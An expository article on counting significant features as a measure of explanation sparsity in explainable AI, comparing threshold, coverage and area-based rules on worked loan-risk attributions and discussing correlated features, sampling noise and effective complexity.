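# Counting significant features as a measure of explanation sparsity, and what the count says about cognitive load

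## What is a sparse explanation, and why count its features?

A sparse explanation of a machine-learning prediction names only a few of the inputs, or features, that the model received. A bank's model may take in an applicant's income, debts, housing and several hundred other facts, while a sparse explanation of why it refused the applicant might name only two of them. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests explanations of model predictions, generally prefer sparse ones. They commonly measure sparsity by setting a threshold and counting the features whose importance passes it. These features are called "significant", though the word doesn't imply a statistical test. The number of significant features in an explanation is its threshold count, and researchers take a lower count to mean that the explanation is easier to read.

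The threshold count needs a score for every feature, which feature attribution provides. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes feature attribution as assigning scores that quantify each feature's influence. Covert and colleagues distinguish explanations of a whole model's behaviour from explanations of individual predictions, such as one patient's diagnosis. The threshold count applies to a single prediction.

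### A loan decision with ten inputs

Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that a borrower will default. The average applicant gets an estimate of 20%, and the bank refuses anyone above 40%. One applicant's estimate is 51%. A feature attribution assigns each of the model's ten inputs a share of the 31-point difference between her estimate and the average.

| Input | Contribution (percentage points of risk) | Share |
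|---|---|---|
| No credit history | +20 | 0.40 |
| Size of the loan | +12.5 | 0.25 |
| Steady job | −7.5 | 0.15 |
| Rents her home | +4 | 0.08 |
| Existing debts | +2.5 | 0.05 |
| Savings | −1.5 | 0.03 |
| Time at current address | +1 | 0.02 |
| Purpose of the loan | +0.5 | 0.01 |
| Number of dependants | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| Has a telephone | 0 | 0 |

The last column holds what matters for most measures of sparsity. A feature's share is its absolute attribution divided by the sum of all the absolute attributions, a formula that Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, include in their survey of ways to score explanations:

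share of feature *i* = |attribution *i*| / (|attribution 1| + … + |attribution *K*|)

Here the absolute values add up to 50 points, so the missing credit history has a share of 20/50, or 0.40. Shares make explanations of different predictions comparable, but they leave out the sign and scale of the contributions. A steady job that helped the applicant looks the same as one that hurt her, and an explanation of a 3-point difference can have the same shares as an explanation of a 31-point one.

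LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for producing the attributions. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. SHAP's attributions always add up to the difference between the average prediction and the one being explained, as the contributions in the table do.

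The averaging matters when features work together. Suppose a model adds 30 points of risk only if a borrower has no credit history and also wants a large loan, and the typical borrower fits neither description. If SHAP reveals the credit history first, the estimate doesn't change, and the loan size then raises it by 30 points. In the opposite order, the credit history raises it by 30. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature 15 points. Both numbers are correct by SHAP's definition, but a reader who sees two separate contributions of 15 points can't tell that neither feature would have mattered alone.

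LIME and SHAP also differ in what determines the length of an explanation. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features at a limit *K* that the user chooses (ten image patches in one example). SHAP has no such cap, and a feature with very little influence still gets a very small number. A low count from LIME may therefore reflect the user's choice of *K*, whereas a low count from SHAP depends on the attributions and the threshold someone applies to them afterwards.

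### Sparse models and sparse explanations

For a long time "sparse" mostly described models. A sparse linear model has few non-zero coefficients, and a sparse decision tree has few leaves. It is tempting to assume that only a sparse model can have sparse explanations, but this is not so, and the linear case shows why. If the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee's attribution for feature *j* in a linear model is

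attribution *j* = *w*ⱼ × (*x*ⱼ − average of *x*ⱼ)

where *w*ⱼ is the model's weight on the feature and *x*ⱼ is this applicant's value. A feature can carry a heavy weight and still receive an attribution of zero, provided the applicant is average on it. A model with 300 inputs, all of them in use, will thus yield a two-feature explanation for someone who is ordinary in 298 respects. The reverse cannot happen under this formula, since a model with three non-zero weights never produces an explanation with more than three features.

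In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of an applicant whose lack of credit history outweighs a job, a bank account and a clean criminal record. That one fact accounts for the refusal, however many inputs the model has. The researchers count the fewest features that must change to reverse a decision, where changing a feature means replacing the applicant's value with a typical one, or a typical value with the applicant's. Real data show much the same pattern. On a German credit dataset, they trained three models that used up to all 20 features. Giving a typical low-risk borrower one of the applicant's values was nearly always enough to produce a high-risk prediction (the averages were 1.00 to 1.10 features). Changing a high-risk prediction to low-risk took 1.58 to 1.74 features on average.

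Sun and colleagues also compared linear models on census income data. A model with 88% of its coefficients at zero needed an average of 1.95 features to produce the prediction in question, and a model with almost no zero coefficients needed 2.30. When they trained a model specifically for short explanations, the average fell to 1.00, although none of its coefficients were zero. On a set of home-equity credit applications, however, reversing a decision took about four features. The number of features that reverse a decision also differs from a threshold count, which depends only on the sizes of the attributions. On a seven-feature model of criminal reoffending, working down the LIME or SHAP ranking until the prediction changed took about half of the features.

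Which kind of sparsity matters depends on who the explanation is for. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) argue in *Improving Decision Sparsity* that a person subject to a decision does not care about variables that played no part in it. That seems right for a loan applicant, but less obviously right for a regulator who wants to know how the model treats everyone else.

### The reason for counting

The usual argument for short explanations is that a reader can take in only so much. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no one can reasonably expect a user to understand why the model made it, even if the user can inspect every weight. Sun and colleagues introduce their measure with an appeal to the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold seven plus or minus two items in memory. American lending rules reflect a similar idea.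 Lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in its official interpretation of the rule, sets no fixed number but considers more than four reasons "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

Recent papers still link sparsity to ease of understanding. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents, presents its complexity scores as measures of how easily a user can interpret an explanation. One of these scores is the fraction of feature groups whose attribution exceeds a threshold. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) concerns sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into separate features, ideally one for each concept a person could name. It requires that only a few features be active on any one input, on the grounds that an attribution with a thousand terms would not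 be cognitively usable.

Hardly anyone would dispute that an explanation with a thousand terms is hard to understand. But researchers also use the count to compare explanations with, for example, four and six significant features, and the thousand-term case doesn't show that six take more effort than four. Subhash and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They define the complexity of an explanation as the cognitive effort a user must exert to understand it, then observe that the formulas in the literature all measure some form of size.

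Using the count to measure effort assumes that each significant feature takes the reader about the same effort to process, and that features below the threshold take little or none. Neither assumption is obviously true. "Has a telephone" and "ratio of revolving debt to available credit" each add one to the count, though the second is probably harder to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, raised a similar worry about "cognitive chunks", their term for the basic units of an explanation. A chunk might be a raw input, a derived property that is meaningful to experts, or a whole example case, and they ask whether people can handle similar numbers of each. The link between count and effort is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that has to be tested with readers.

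### Measures with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim also introduced the standard terms for such tests. In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation in a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. A typical one is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formula. The threshold count is a functionally-grounded measure because code can compute it without anyone reading the explanation.

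Researchers have good reasons to evaluate explanations without user studies, which take time and money and rely on ratings that can vary. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review that sorts the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups, cites findings that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with the participant's cultural background. Dembinsky and colleagues still regard evaluation with people as the gold standard for whether explanations help anyone. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, which is stricter than common practice, sparser results count in a method's favour only if human experiments have already justified using sparsity as a measure.

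A recent experiment ran a check of this kind, though it tested the correctness of explanations and not their length. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The highlighting overlapped the region that determined the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants' average accuracy was 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was detectably lower at 70% overlap than at 85%, but it did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 participants could describe the pattern the AI used.

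So a formula's value can change steadily over a range in which readers barely differ. This experiment leaves open whether the threshold count behaves this way, because Baer and colleagues deliberately kept the look of the highlighting constant. They had good reason to, since earlier studies had compared explanation methods that differed in sparsity and complexity as well as correctness, which made it impossible to attribute the results to any one of these. A fair test of the count has to vary the number of features while holding correctness constant.

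### Short but unfaithful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Baer and colleagues call it *correctness*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of the model's reasons. If the account is false, the judge may be worse off than with no account.

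The threshold count cannot detect this problem, because it is computed only from the attributions and the threshold. If the bank's model had actually relied on the applicant's postcode, the explanation "no credit history" would still have a count of one. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a real classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A list of three religious words would have hidden this fault while being just as short and far more plausible.

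An explanation can also mislead by being too short. If the loan table kept only its top two rows, every remaining statement would be true, but the applicant would no longer learn that her steady job counted in her favour. LIME makes the compromise between faithfulness and simplicity explicit by looking for a formula that stays close to the model near the input being explained and is simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even near that input, there may be no faithful explanation of the required form. Faithfulness and simplicity do not always conflict. Subhash and colleagues point out that a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation is both faithful and easy to follow.

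A faithfulness score reported next to the count is also a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these scores rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

### Three attributions

To compare simplicity alone, we assume that the three attributions below are equally faithful to their respective models and differ only in how they distribute importance. Attribution A has the shares from the loan example, and B and C also cover ten features.

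| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Which of the three explanations is simplest depends on the measure. C has only four features, but none stands out as the main reason. B has an obvious main reason that outweighs everything else combined. The remaining 40% is spread over nine features, which are individually minor but together too large to ignore. A tapers off gradually, with 80% of the total in its first three features and no natural place to stop reading. Ranked by the number of non-zero features, C is simplest with four, followed by A with nine and B with ten. Ranking by the size of the largest share reverses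 that order. Neither ranking is based on how people read the explanations, and it is quite possible that they would find A the easiest.

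## How are the significant features counted, and how is the threshold chosen?

Counting every non-zero feature makes C the simplest of the three attributions, but it treats a feature with a share of 0.001 the same as one with a share of 0.60. Many researchers therefore set a threshold, though they compare different quantities with it. In the formulas below, *s*ᵢ is the share of feature *i*, *s*max is the largest share, and *K* is the number of features the model received.

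### The counting rules

The simplest rule has no threshold at all:

non-zero count = number of features with *s*ᵢ > 0

Counting non-zero attributions suits LIME, which caps the number of features. For methods that seldom return an exact zero, the count is close to the number of model inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) state their aim as minimising the number of non-zero attributions, but they compute the entropy of the features' shares of total importance, which measures how evenly importance is spread.

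A fixed threshold *t* on the share gives the usual form of the threshold count:

threshold count = number of features with *s*ᵢ ≥ *t*

Since the shares add up to 1, at most 1/*t* features can pass a threshold of *t*, which means 20 at a threshold of 5%. If a large model has 500 inputs that all matter equally, each has a share of 0.002 and the count at that threshold is zero, so the explanation looks simpler than one with a single feature.

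Comparing each feature with the largest one avoids this problem, because the largest always passes:

relative count = number of features with *s*ᵢ ≥ *r* × *s*max

With *r* at 10%, the cut-off is a share of 0.04 in A, 0.06 in B and 0.025 in C. Under this rule and the previous one, a feature can stop counting even if its own contribution stays the same. For example, if the missing credit history had added 40 points of risk instead of 20, the applicant's existing debts would still add 2.5 points, but they would no longer count under either rule.

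The coverage count works down the ranking until the shares add up to a stated fraction *c*:

coverage count = smallest *k* for which the *k* largest shares add up to at least *c*

At 95% coverage, A needs six features, since the first five reach 0.93 and the sixth brings the total to 0.96. B needs nine, including only eight of its nine identical small features.

Dividing any of these counts by *K* gives a fraction of all features. An explanation can have a higher count than another but a lower fraction. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) counts only features with positive attributions, a rule that would leave out the loan applicant's steady job. SHAP gave 20 to 25 such features on a dataset with 92 inputs, and 59 to 90 on a dataset with 478. The second set of explanations is about three times as long, yet it uses a smaller fraction of the inputs (12–19%, against 22–27%).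 The count seems more relevant to reading effort, since people don't read the inputs that an explanation leaves out.

Warnecke and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, avoid choosing a threshold by using all of them. They scale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1, and for every *r* from 0 to 1 they compute the fraction of features within *r* of zero, which they call the mass around zero:

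MAZ(*r*) = (number of features with |scaled attribution| ≤ *r*) / *K*

In a sparse explanation, most features have importance scores close to zero, so the curve rises steeply at the start. The area under the curve summarises sparsity in one number, and a larger area means a sparser explanation.

The area uses less information than it appears to. Suppose the scaling divides every attribution by the largest absolute one. A feature of scaled size *z* is then inside the window for every *r* from *z* to 1, so the area equals 1 minus the average scaled size. Because the scaled size is *s*ᵢ/*s*max and the shares add up to 1, this simplifies to

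area = 1 − 1 / (*K* × *s*max)

The area depends only on the number of inputs and the largest share. For A, it would be 0.75 however the other nine features divided the remaining 60%, as long as none of them had a larger share than the first. Averaging over every threshold therefore ranks explanations with the same number of inputs in the same order as ranking them by their largest share.

| Rule | A | B | C |
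|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero attributions | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Share of at least 5% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Share of at least 4% | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| At least 10% of the largest | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 95% coverage | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Fraction of features with a share of at least 5% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Area under the curve (higher is sparser) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

### Which rules are in use

The German research centre DFKI hosts an online catalogue of the measures that Dembinsky and colleagues collected for their review. Its entry on explanation size cites nine papers that use a norm of the attributions (the non-zero count is loosely called the "L0 norm") and five that count the features above a threshold. It cites one paper each for dividing by input size and for combining many thresholds into a curve. The entry also lists entropy and the Gini index, which need no threshold. It doesn't recommend a threshold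 for the measures that need one.

Network security research still uses the curve. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) draws it at thresholds spaced 0.1 apart. *False Sense of Security* (2023), which studies classifiers that detect machine-generated domain names, scales the absolute attributions to between 0 and 1 before computing the area. It then combines the area with a fidelity score to guard against explanations that are short but unfaithful.

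*DocXEval* calculates the fraction of feature groups whose share of the total attribution passes a threshold of 0.001. Its inputs can have thousands of features. In an input with 2,000 groups, a perfectly even attribution would give each group a share of 0.0005. No group would pass, so the least selective explanation possible would get the best score. *DocXEval* also compares how different complexity measures rank the same explanations. The rankings by this fraction, by entropy and by the Gini index correlated moderately, at about 0.54 to 0.66. The fraction showed no correlation with effective complexity, which depends on how the model's output responds when features change.

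*IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) uses a third threshold, set 20% above the share each feature would have if all were equally important. With ten features, that is 0.12. In a worked example, Warnecke and colleagues use 0.2 on their scaled attributions, or one-fifth of the largest. In our three attributions, nine features in A, ten in B and four in C pass the *DocXEval* threshold. Three, one and four pass each of the other two. The order from simplest to most complex is therefore C, A, B with the *DocXEval* threshold and B, A, C with the others, so two careful papers could report opposite results from identical attributions.

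### How much the threshold matters

B shows the problem most clearly because its nine small features all have a share of 0.0444, so any threshold on the share counts all of them or none. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 4% raises B's count from one significant feature to ten, which changes it from the simplest of the three to the most complex.

The count for an attribution that tapers off, like A, changes more gradually with the threshold, but its rank relative to other attributions can still change. A has more significant features than C at thresholds up to 5%, the same number from there up to 8%, and fewer between 8% and 25%. The count can also depend on whether a feature's share must be "at least" or "more than" the threshold. The applicant's existing debts have a share of exactly 5% in A, so at a 5% threshold A has five significant features under "at least" and four under "more than",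 which would tie it with C.

The coverage count has no cut-off for individual features, but the coverage level has the same kind of influence:

| Coverage level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 6 | 9 | 4 |

B is simplest at 50%, A at 80% and C at 95%. If a paper reported only one of these rows, readers would not see that the result depends on the threshold.

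Real attributions are sometimes more stable than this. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared two versions of the language model GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing the correct name to complete a sentence. One version was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and the other was fine-tuned on inputs altered to mislead it. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, and the attributions were averaged over many prompts.

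| Version | Active features | 50% coverage | 80% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,612 | 48 | 193 | 343 |
| Training on misleading inputs | 1,196 | 43 | 163 | 276 |

The second version needs fewer features at every coverage level, so the ranking by count doesn't depend on the coverage chosen. The counts do grow six- or sevenfold between 50% and 90% coverage. At 90%, however, the second version needs a larger fraction of its active features, 23.1% compared with 21.3% for the first. Elimadi prefers the absolute count because a fraction doesn't measure how much someone would have to inspect.

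The ranking did reverse when Elimadi measured circuits, the sets of connections inside the network that reproduce its behaviour. To recover 70% of the behaviour, the ordinary version needed 512 connections and the other needed 1,000. To recover 95%, the ordinary version needed 16,000 and the other needed 2,000. Elimadi argues for trusting the higher level because a set of connections that recovers less than 85% does not reproduce the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit.

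Thresholds on attributions rarely have such a direct justification. *IMEX* argues that a threshold must exceed the level of equal importance, since otherwise a perfectly even attribution would make every feature significant. This is a good reason for going above that level, but not for choosing 20% over 10% or 50%, and the paper leaves the effect of other values to future work. Ideally the threshold would mark the point below which readers ignore a feature, but finding that point requires studying readers. Until that is done, a ranking that holds over a wide range of thresholds deserves more confidence than one at a single threshold. In Warnecke and colleagues' example, a malicious Android app, one explanation method marked 14 features as relevant and another marked 2,048. A gap that large probably doesn't depend much on the threshold, but a gap between four features and five may be due entirely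 to it.

### Correlated features

The count also depends on how many columns record the same fact. Suppose a bank stores both monthly income and annual salary. If the two columns carry the same information, the one that a Shapley method such as SHAP reveals second adds nothing, and each is revealed second in half of the orders. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) finds that each feature in a fully correlated pair receives half the attribution it would have received alone.

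How a split changes the count depends on the size of the feature. A has five significant features at the 5% threshold. If its 0.40 feature splits into two equal halves, each has a share of 0.20 and passes, so the count rises to six. If the 0.08 feature splits instead, each half has a share of 0.04 and fails, so the count falls to four. In general, a feature with share *s* that splits into *m* equal parts contributes *m* to the count if *s*/*m* is at least *t*, and otherwise contributes nothing. The 0.40 feature could split eight ways and bring the count to 12. If it split nine ways, every part would fall below the threshold, and the explanation would omit the main reason for the refusal.

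The nine small features of B also have the values you get by dividing 0.40 into nine equal parts. B could therefore be an explanation with only two reasons, one of them recorded in nine overlapping columns. Someone who knew this would count two parts, but neither the 5% nor the 4% threshold gives that count.

The coverage count has a slight advantage because splitting a feature can never lower it. At 95% coverage, either of the two-way splits in A raises the count from six to seven.

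Whether the credit splits depends on how the method handles a feature it has not yet revealed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) distinguishes two approaches. Conditional Shapley values account for what the known features imply about the hidden ones, and they tend to spread credit among correlated features. Marginal Shapley values do not account for those implications and describe the formula the model uses, so if the formula contains only annual salary, monthly income gets no credit.

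*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes an extreme case of the conditional approach. When a method estimates the conditional values directly from a dataset of precise measurements, hardly any two people share a value, so the first feature revealed is enough to identify the person and gets all the credit. Averaging over every order then gives all the features identical attributions. With ten features, each would have a share of 0.10 and all would pass a 5% threshold. With 25, each would have a share of 0.04 and none would pass.

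*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP can also give correlated features attributions of opposite sign. Suppose the loan model used two overlapping measures of debt, and their contributions were +10 and −7.5 points instead of a single +2.5. The net effect on the applicant's risk is the same, but the absolute contributions add up to 65 points instead of 50. Both debt measures pass the 5% threshold, the count rises to six, and every other feature's share shrinks.

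The obvious remedy is to treat correlated features as one. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) recommends this for strongly correlated predictors in lending, and *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) scores whole groups directly. Grouping would give B its count of two, but it also adds the choice of how strongly two features must correlate to count as one.

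### Columns, words and pixels

A similar problem arises when one fact occupies several columns. Many models can't take a word such as "rents" as an input, so software converts the housing field into separate yes-or-no columns for renting, owning and living rent-free, which is called one-hot encoding. The 4 points of risk for renting might then be split across these columns as 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 points. Their shares are 4.8%, 2.4% and 0.8%, all below 5%, so A's count falls from five to four. Adding the three attributions together before counting restores the original feature.

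Language models need more grouping than this, because they represent each token (a word or a piece of one) by hundreds of numbers. *DocXEval* adds up the attributions within each word and each image patch, then scales the totals down for larger groups so that a long word doesn't look important merely because it has many pieces. The benchmark groups attributions because some methods score whole groups from the start while others score every number separately, so comparing their raw outputs would favour the coarser method. The same reason applies to any comparison of counts.

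Grouping features can also hide some of them. In one document from the benchmark, some words had positive attributions for their text and negative ones for their position on the page. When the researchers combined the two, some of these words had almost no attribution left. Counting text and position separately might have given two significant features for such a word, where the combined version had none.

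The problem is most extreme when the features are pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so an even attribution gives each a share of about 0.00002. Usually no pixel will pass a 5% threshold, while a very low threshold may pass thousands of pixels that a viewer sees as a single dog. Dividing the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels leaves a more manageable 196 units, but the patch edges may not match the edges of anything in the picture. The count also doesn't show where the significant pixels are. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that an attribution focused on the object and one focused on a few noise pixels can have similar concentration scores.

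### Sampling noise

In practice, the attributions are often estimates. Exact SHAP values require the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software usually works from a random sample of subsets. Running it again gives slightly different attributions and sometimes a different count of significant features.

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) measured how reliable the resulting rankings are. They took 30 cases from a German credit dataset with 20 features, computed SHAP values 50 times for each case, and tested how many of the top ranks they could confirm. In more than a quarter of the cases, they could not confirm even the top-ranked feature at a 5% error rate. They could typically confirm one rank at that error rate and two at 20%.

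More sampling helps, but close calls need a lot of it. By Goldwasser and Hooker's formula, the sample needed to separate two features grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the sample. The same is true of the gap between a feature and a threshold. A's fifth feature lies exactly on the 5% line, so no amount of sampling will settle which side it belongs on.

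Noise can also bias the count. Suppose each share in B has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each of the nine small features then has about a 13% chance of landing above 5%, and on average 1.2 of them will, so the expected count is about 2.2 when the true count is one. Averaging the count over many runs won't remove this bias, but averaging the attributions before counting will reduce it.

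The choice of explanation method can matter more than noise. Warnecke and colleagues compared the ten top-ranked features from six methods and found considerable differences. For a system that looks for security flaws in source code, every method produced a different top ten.

### Large or statistically significant?

The threshold count calls a feature significant if its share is large, whereas a statistician would call it significant if the data could distinguish its effect from zero, however small the effect. Suppose sampling puts the contribution of the loan's purpose at 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.1. The estimate is five standard errors from zero, so the effect is almost certainly real, but its share of 0.01 is below every threshold in the first table. Now suppose the size of the loan contributes 12.5 points with a standard error of 8. Its share of 0.25 is the second largest,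 yet a conventional test couldn't rule out an effect of zero. Enough sampling would make any non-zero attribution statistically significant, so the number of statistically significant features depends partly on the number of samples.

Resampling offers a more informative test. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, developed a version for single predictions. For the loan applicant it would run as follows:

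1. Record the model's estimate of her risk, which is 51%.
2. Replace one feature, such as the size of the loan, with a random value that would be plausible given her other characteristics, and run the model again.
3. Repeat this many times, say 999.
4. Count the replacements that give a risk of 51% or more, add one, and divide by 1,000. If there are 29 of them, the *p*-value is 0.03.
5. Do the same for the other features, then correct for having run several tests.

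For the last step, Burns and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false discoveries among the features selected. With ten features and a 5% limit, a feature that is the only discovery needs a *p*-value of 0.005 or less, which requires at least 199 replacements. As described here, the test finds only features that raised the risk, so detecting the steady job would require a two-sided version.

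In a typical neural network, changing any input changes the output at least slightly, so the hypothesis that a feature has exactly no effect is always false. Burns and colleagues therefore test whether the output is surprisingly high compared with what other plausible values of the feature would have produced.

A large attribution can fail this test. If 30% of otherwise similar applicants also have no credit history, about 30% of the replacements will leave the feature unchanged and return the same 51%. The *p*-value will then be at least roughly 0.30, even though the missing history has the largest share in the table. The two results are consistent because SHAP compared the applicant with the average borrower, while the test compared her with people like her, among whom having no credit history isn't unusual.

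The two approaches can also select different features altogether. In a photograph of two impalas that Burns and colleagues use as an example, LIME selected the one on the left, and a faster version of their test selected the one on the right. Replacing the right-hand impala sharply lowered the model's confidence that the picture showed an impala, while replacing the left-hand one made almost no difference.

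Other tests apply to a whole dataset. *The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) introduced one that gives each feature a *p*-value for how useful it is for prediction in general. A feature can pass such a test without influencing a particular applicant's result, so these *p*-values can't determine which features belong in the explanation of that result.

### What a paper has to report

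Readers can compare two counts only if they know how each was produced. A paper should therefore name the attribution method, the output it explains, the baseline it compares against, the treatment of correlated features and the number of samples. It should also say what counts as one feature, including how columns, words or pixels were grouped. Finally, it should give the counting rule, the scaling, the exact threshold, whether a feature equal to the threshold passes, and the total number of features. These settings take up little space. *DocXEval* lists settings such as the threshold of 0.001 and the 200 samples used for SHAP in short appendix tables.

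An average count over many predictions needs a measure of spread, because an average of 5.5 could mean that every explanation has five or six features, or that half have one and half have ten. The most useful addition would be the sorted shares, at least for a sample of predictions. Readers can compute every rule in the first table from these shares, so they could apply another threshold without repeating the experiment.

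## How many features does the prediction itself depend on?

The counts described so far require only a list of attributions. Other measures require rerunning the model on altered inputs to count how many features it takes to preserve or change the prediction.

### Effective complexity

The best known of these measures comes from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. They define effective complexity as the smallest number of top-ranked features that must keep their values for the prediction to stay roughly the same. The calculation uses the attributions only as a ranking:

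1. Sort the features by absolute attribution, largest first.
2. Hold the top *k* features at their actual values, starting with *k* = 1.
3. Give all the other features random values, many times over, and run the model each time.
4. Average the loss, a penalty for how far each output is from the original prediction.
5. If the average is below a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise add the next feature and repeat.

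effective complexity = smallest *k* for which the expected loss, with the top *k* features held fixed, is below the tolerance

The loan example shows how this differs from a threshold count. Suppose the bank's model simply adds up the ten contributions, the inputs are independent, and the loss is the squared error in percentage points. Call a feature free if the calculation lets it vary. Each contribution is relative to the average borrower, so it averages zero over all borrowers, and the expected loss works out as

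expected loss = (sum of the free features' contributions)² + (sum of the variances of those contributions among borrowers)

Suppose also that the three largest contributions have standard deviations of at least 6 points among borrowers, the next six have standard deviations of 2 points, and having a telephone affects nobody. With the top three features fixed, the typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is 7.7 points. It falls to 4.9 with four features, 4.03 with five and 3.6 with six. Effective complexity is therefore four at a tolerance of 5 points and six at a tolerance of 4.

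Now suppose that time at the current address matters a great deal for many borrowers, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but that this applicant is close to average. Her contribution is still 1 point and her threshold count at 5% is still five, but effective complexity at a tolerance of 5 points rises from four to seven, because time at address ranks seventh and the estimates vary too much until it is fixed. The attribution reflects how far her value moved the estimate, whereas effective complexity reflects how uncertain the estimate would be if nobody knew her value. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that a good attribution should be proportional to this uncertainty, but the example shows that SHAP's attributions need not be.

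### What the first tests found

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared three methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. The first uses the gradient alone, and the second multiplies it by the input's value. The third, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input before multiplying. They tested the methods on a mathematical function and a news text, and included random scores as a check in the function test.

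| Source of the ranking | Function: non-zero count | Function: effective complexity | Text: non-zero count | Text: effective complexity | Altered texts that kept their topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3 | 25 | 17 | 0.77 |
| Input × gradient | 4 | 3 | 25 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 6 | 6 | – | – | – |

The function has six inputs between 0 and 1, the last two of which do nothing:

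*f* = ⅔ e^(*x*₀ + *x*₁) − *x*₃ sin(*x*₂) + *x*₂

At the chosen point, *x*₃ is 0.99, so the last two terms nearly cancel, and varying *x*₂ over its whole range changes the output by only about 0.17. The function depends on *x*₂, but three inputs are enough to predict the output at this point. An attribution that considers each input separately can miss this, because *x*₂ becomes unimportant only once *x*₃ is fixed.

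Integrated gradients needed a fourth input because it ranked *x*₀ below both *x*₂ and *x*₃, and leaving *x*₀ free lets the output vary by about 1.85. Every method explained the same function at the same point, so the difference between three and four comes entirely from the ranking. A high effective complexity can therefore mean either that the prediction depends on many features or that the explanation ranked them badly. This dependence on the ranking also offers some protection against false explanations. If a bank's model relied on the applicant's postcode but the explanation ranked it last, effective complexity would keep rising until the calculation included the postcode.

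A neural network had to identify the topic of the news text, which was about mercenaries accused of plotting a coup. The non-zero count was 25 for all three methods, while effective complexity ranged from 6 to 17. As a check, the researchers kept as many of each method's top-ranked words as its effective complexity and replaced the rest with random words. For each method, the network chose the same topic for about three-quarters of the altered texts, so six words from one ranking preserved the prediction about as often as 17 from another.

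The similar proportions are not very surprising, since each count was the number of features at which its ranking met the tolerance. The tolerance limits only the average loss, and roughly one altered text in four still changed topic.

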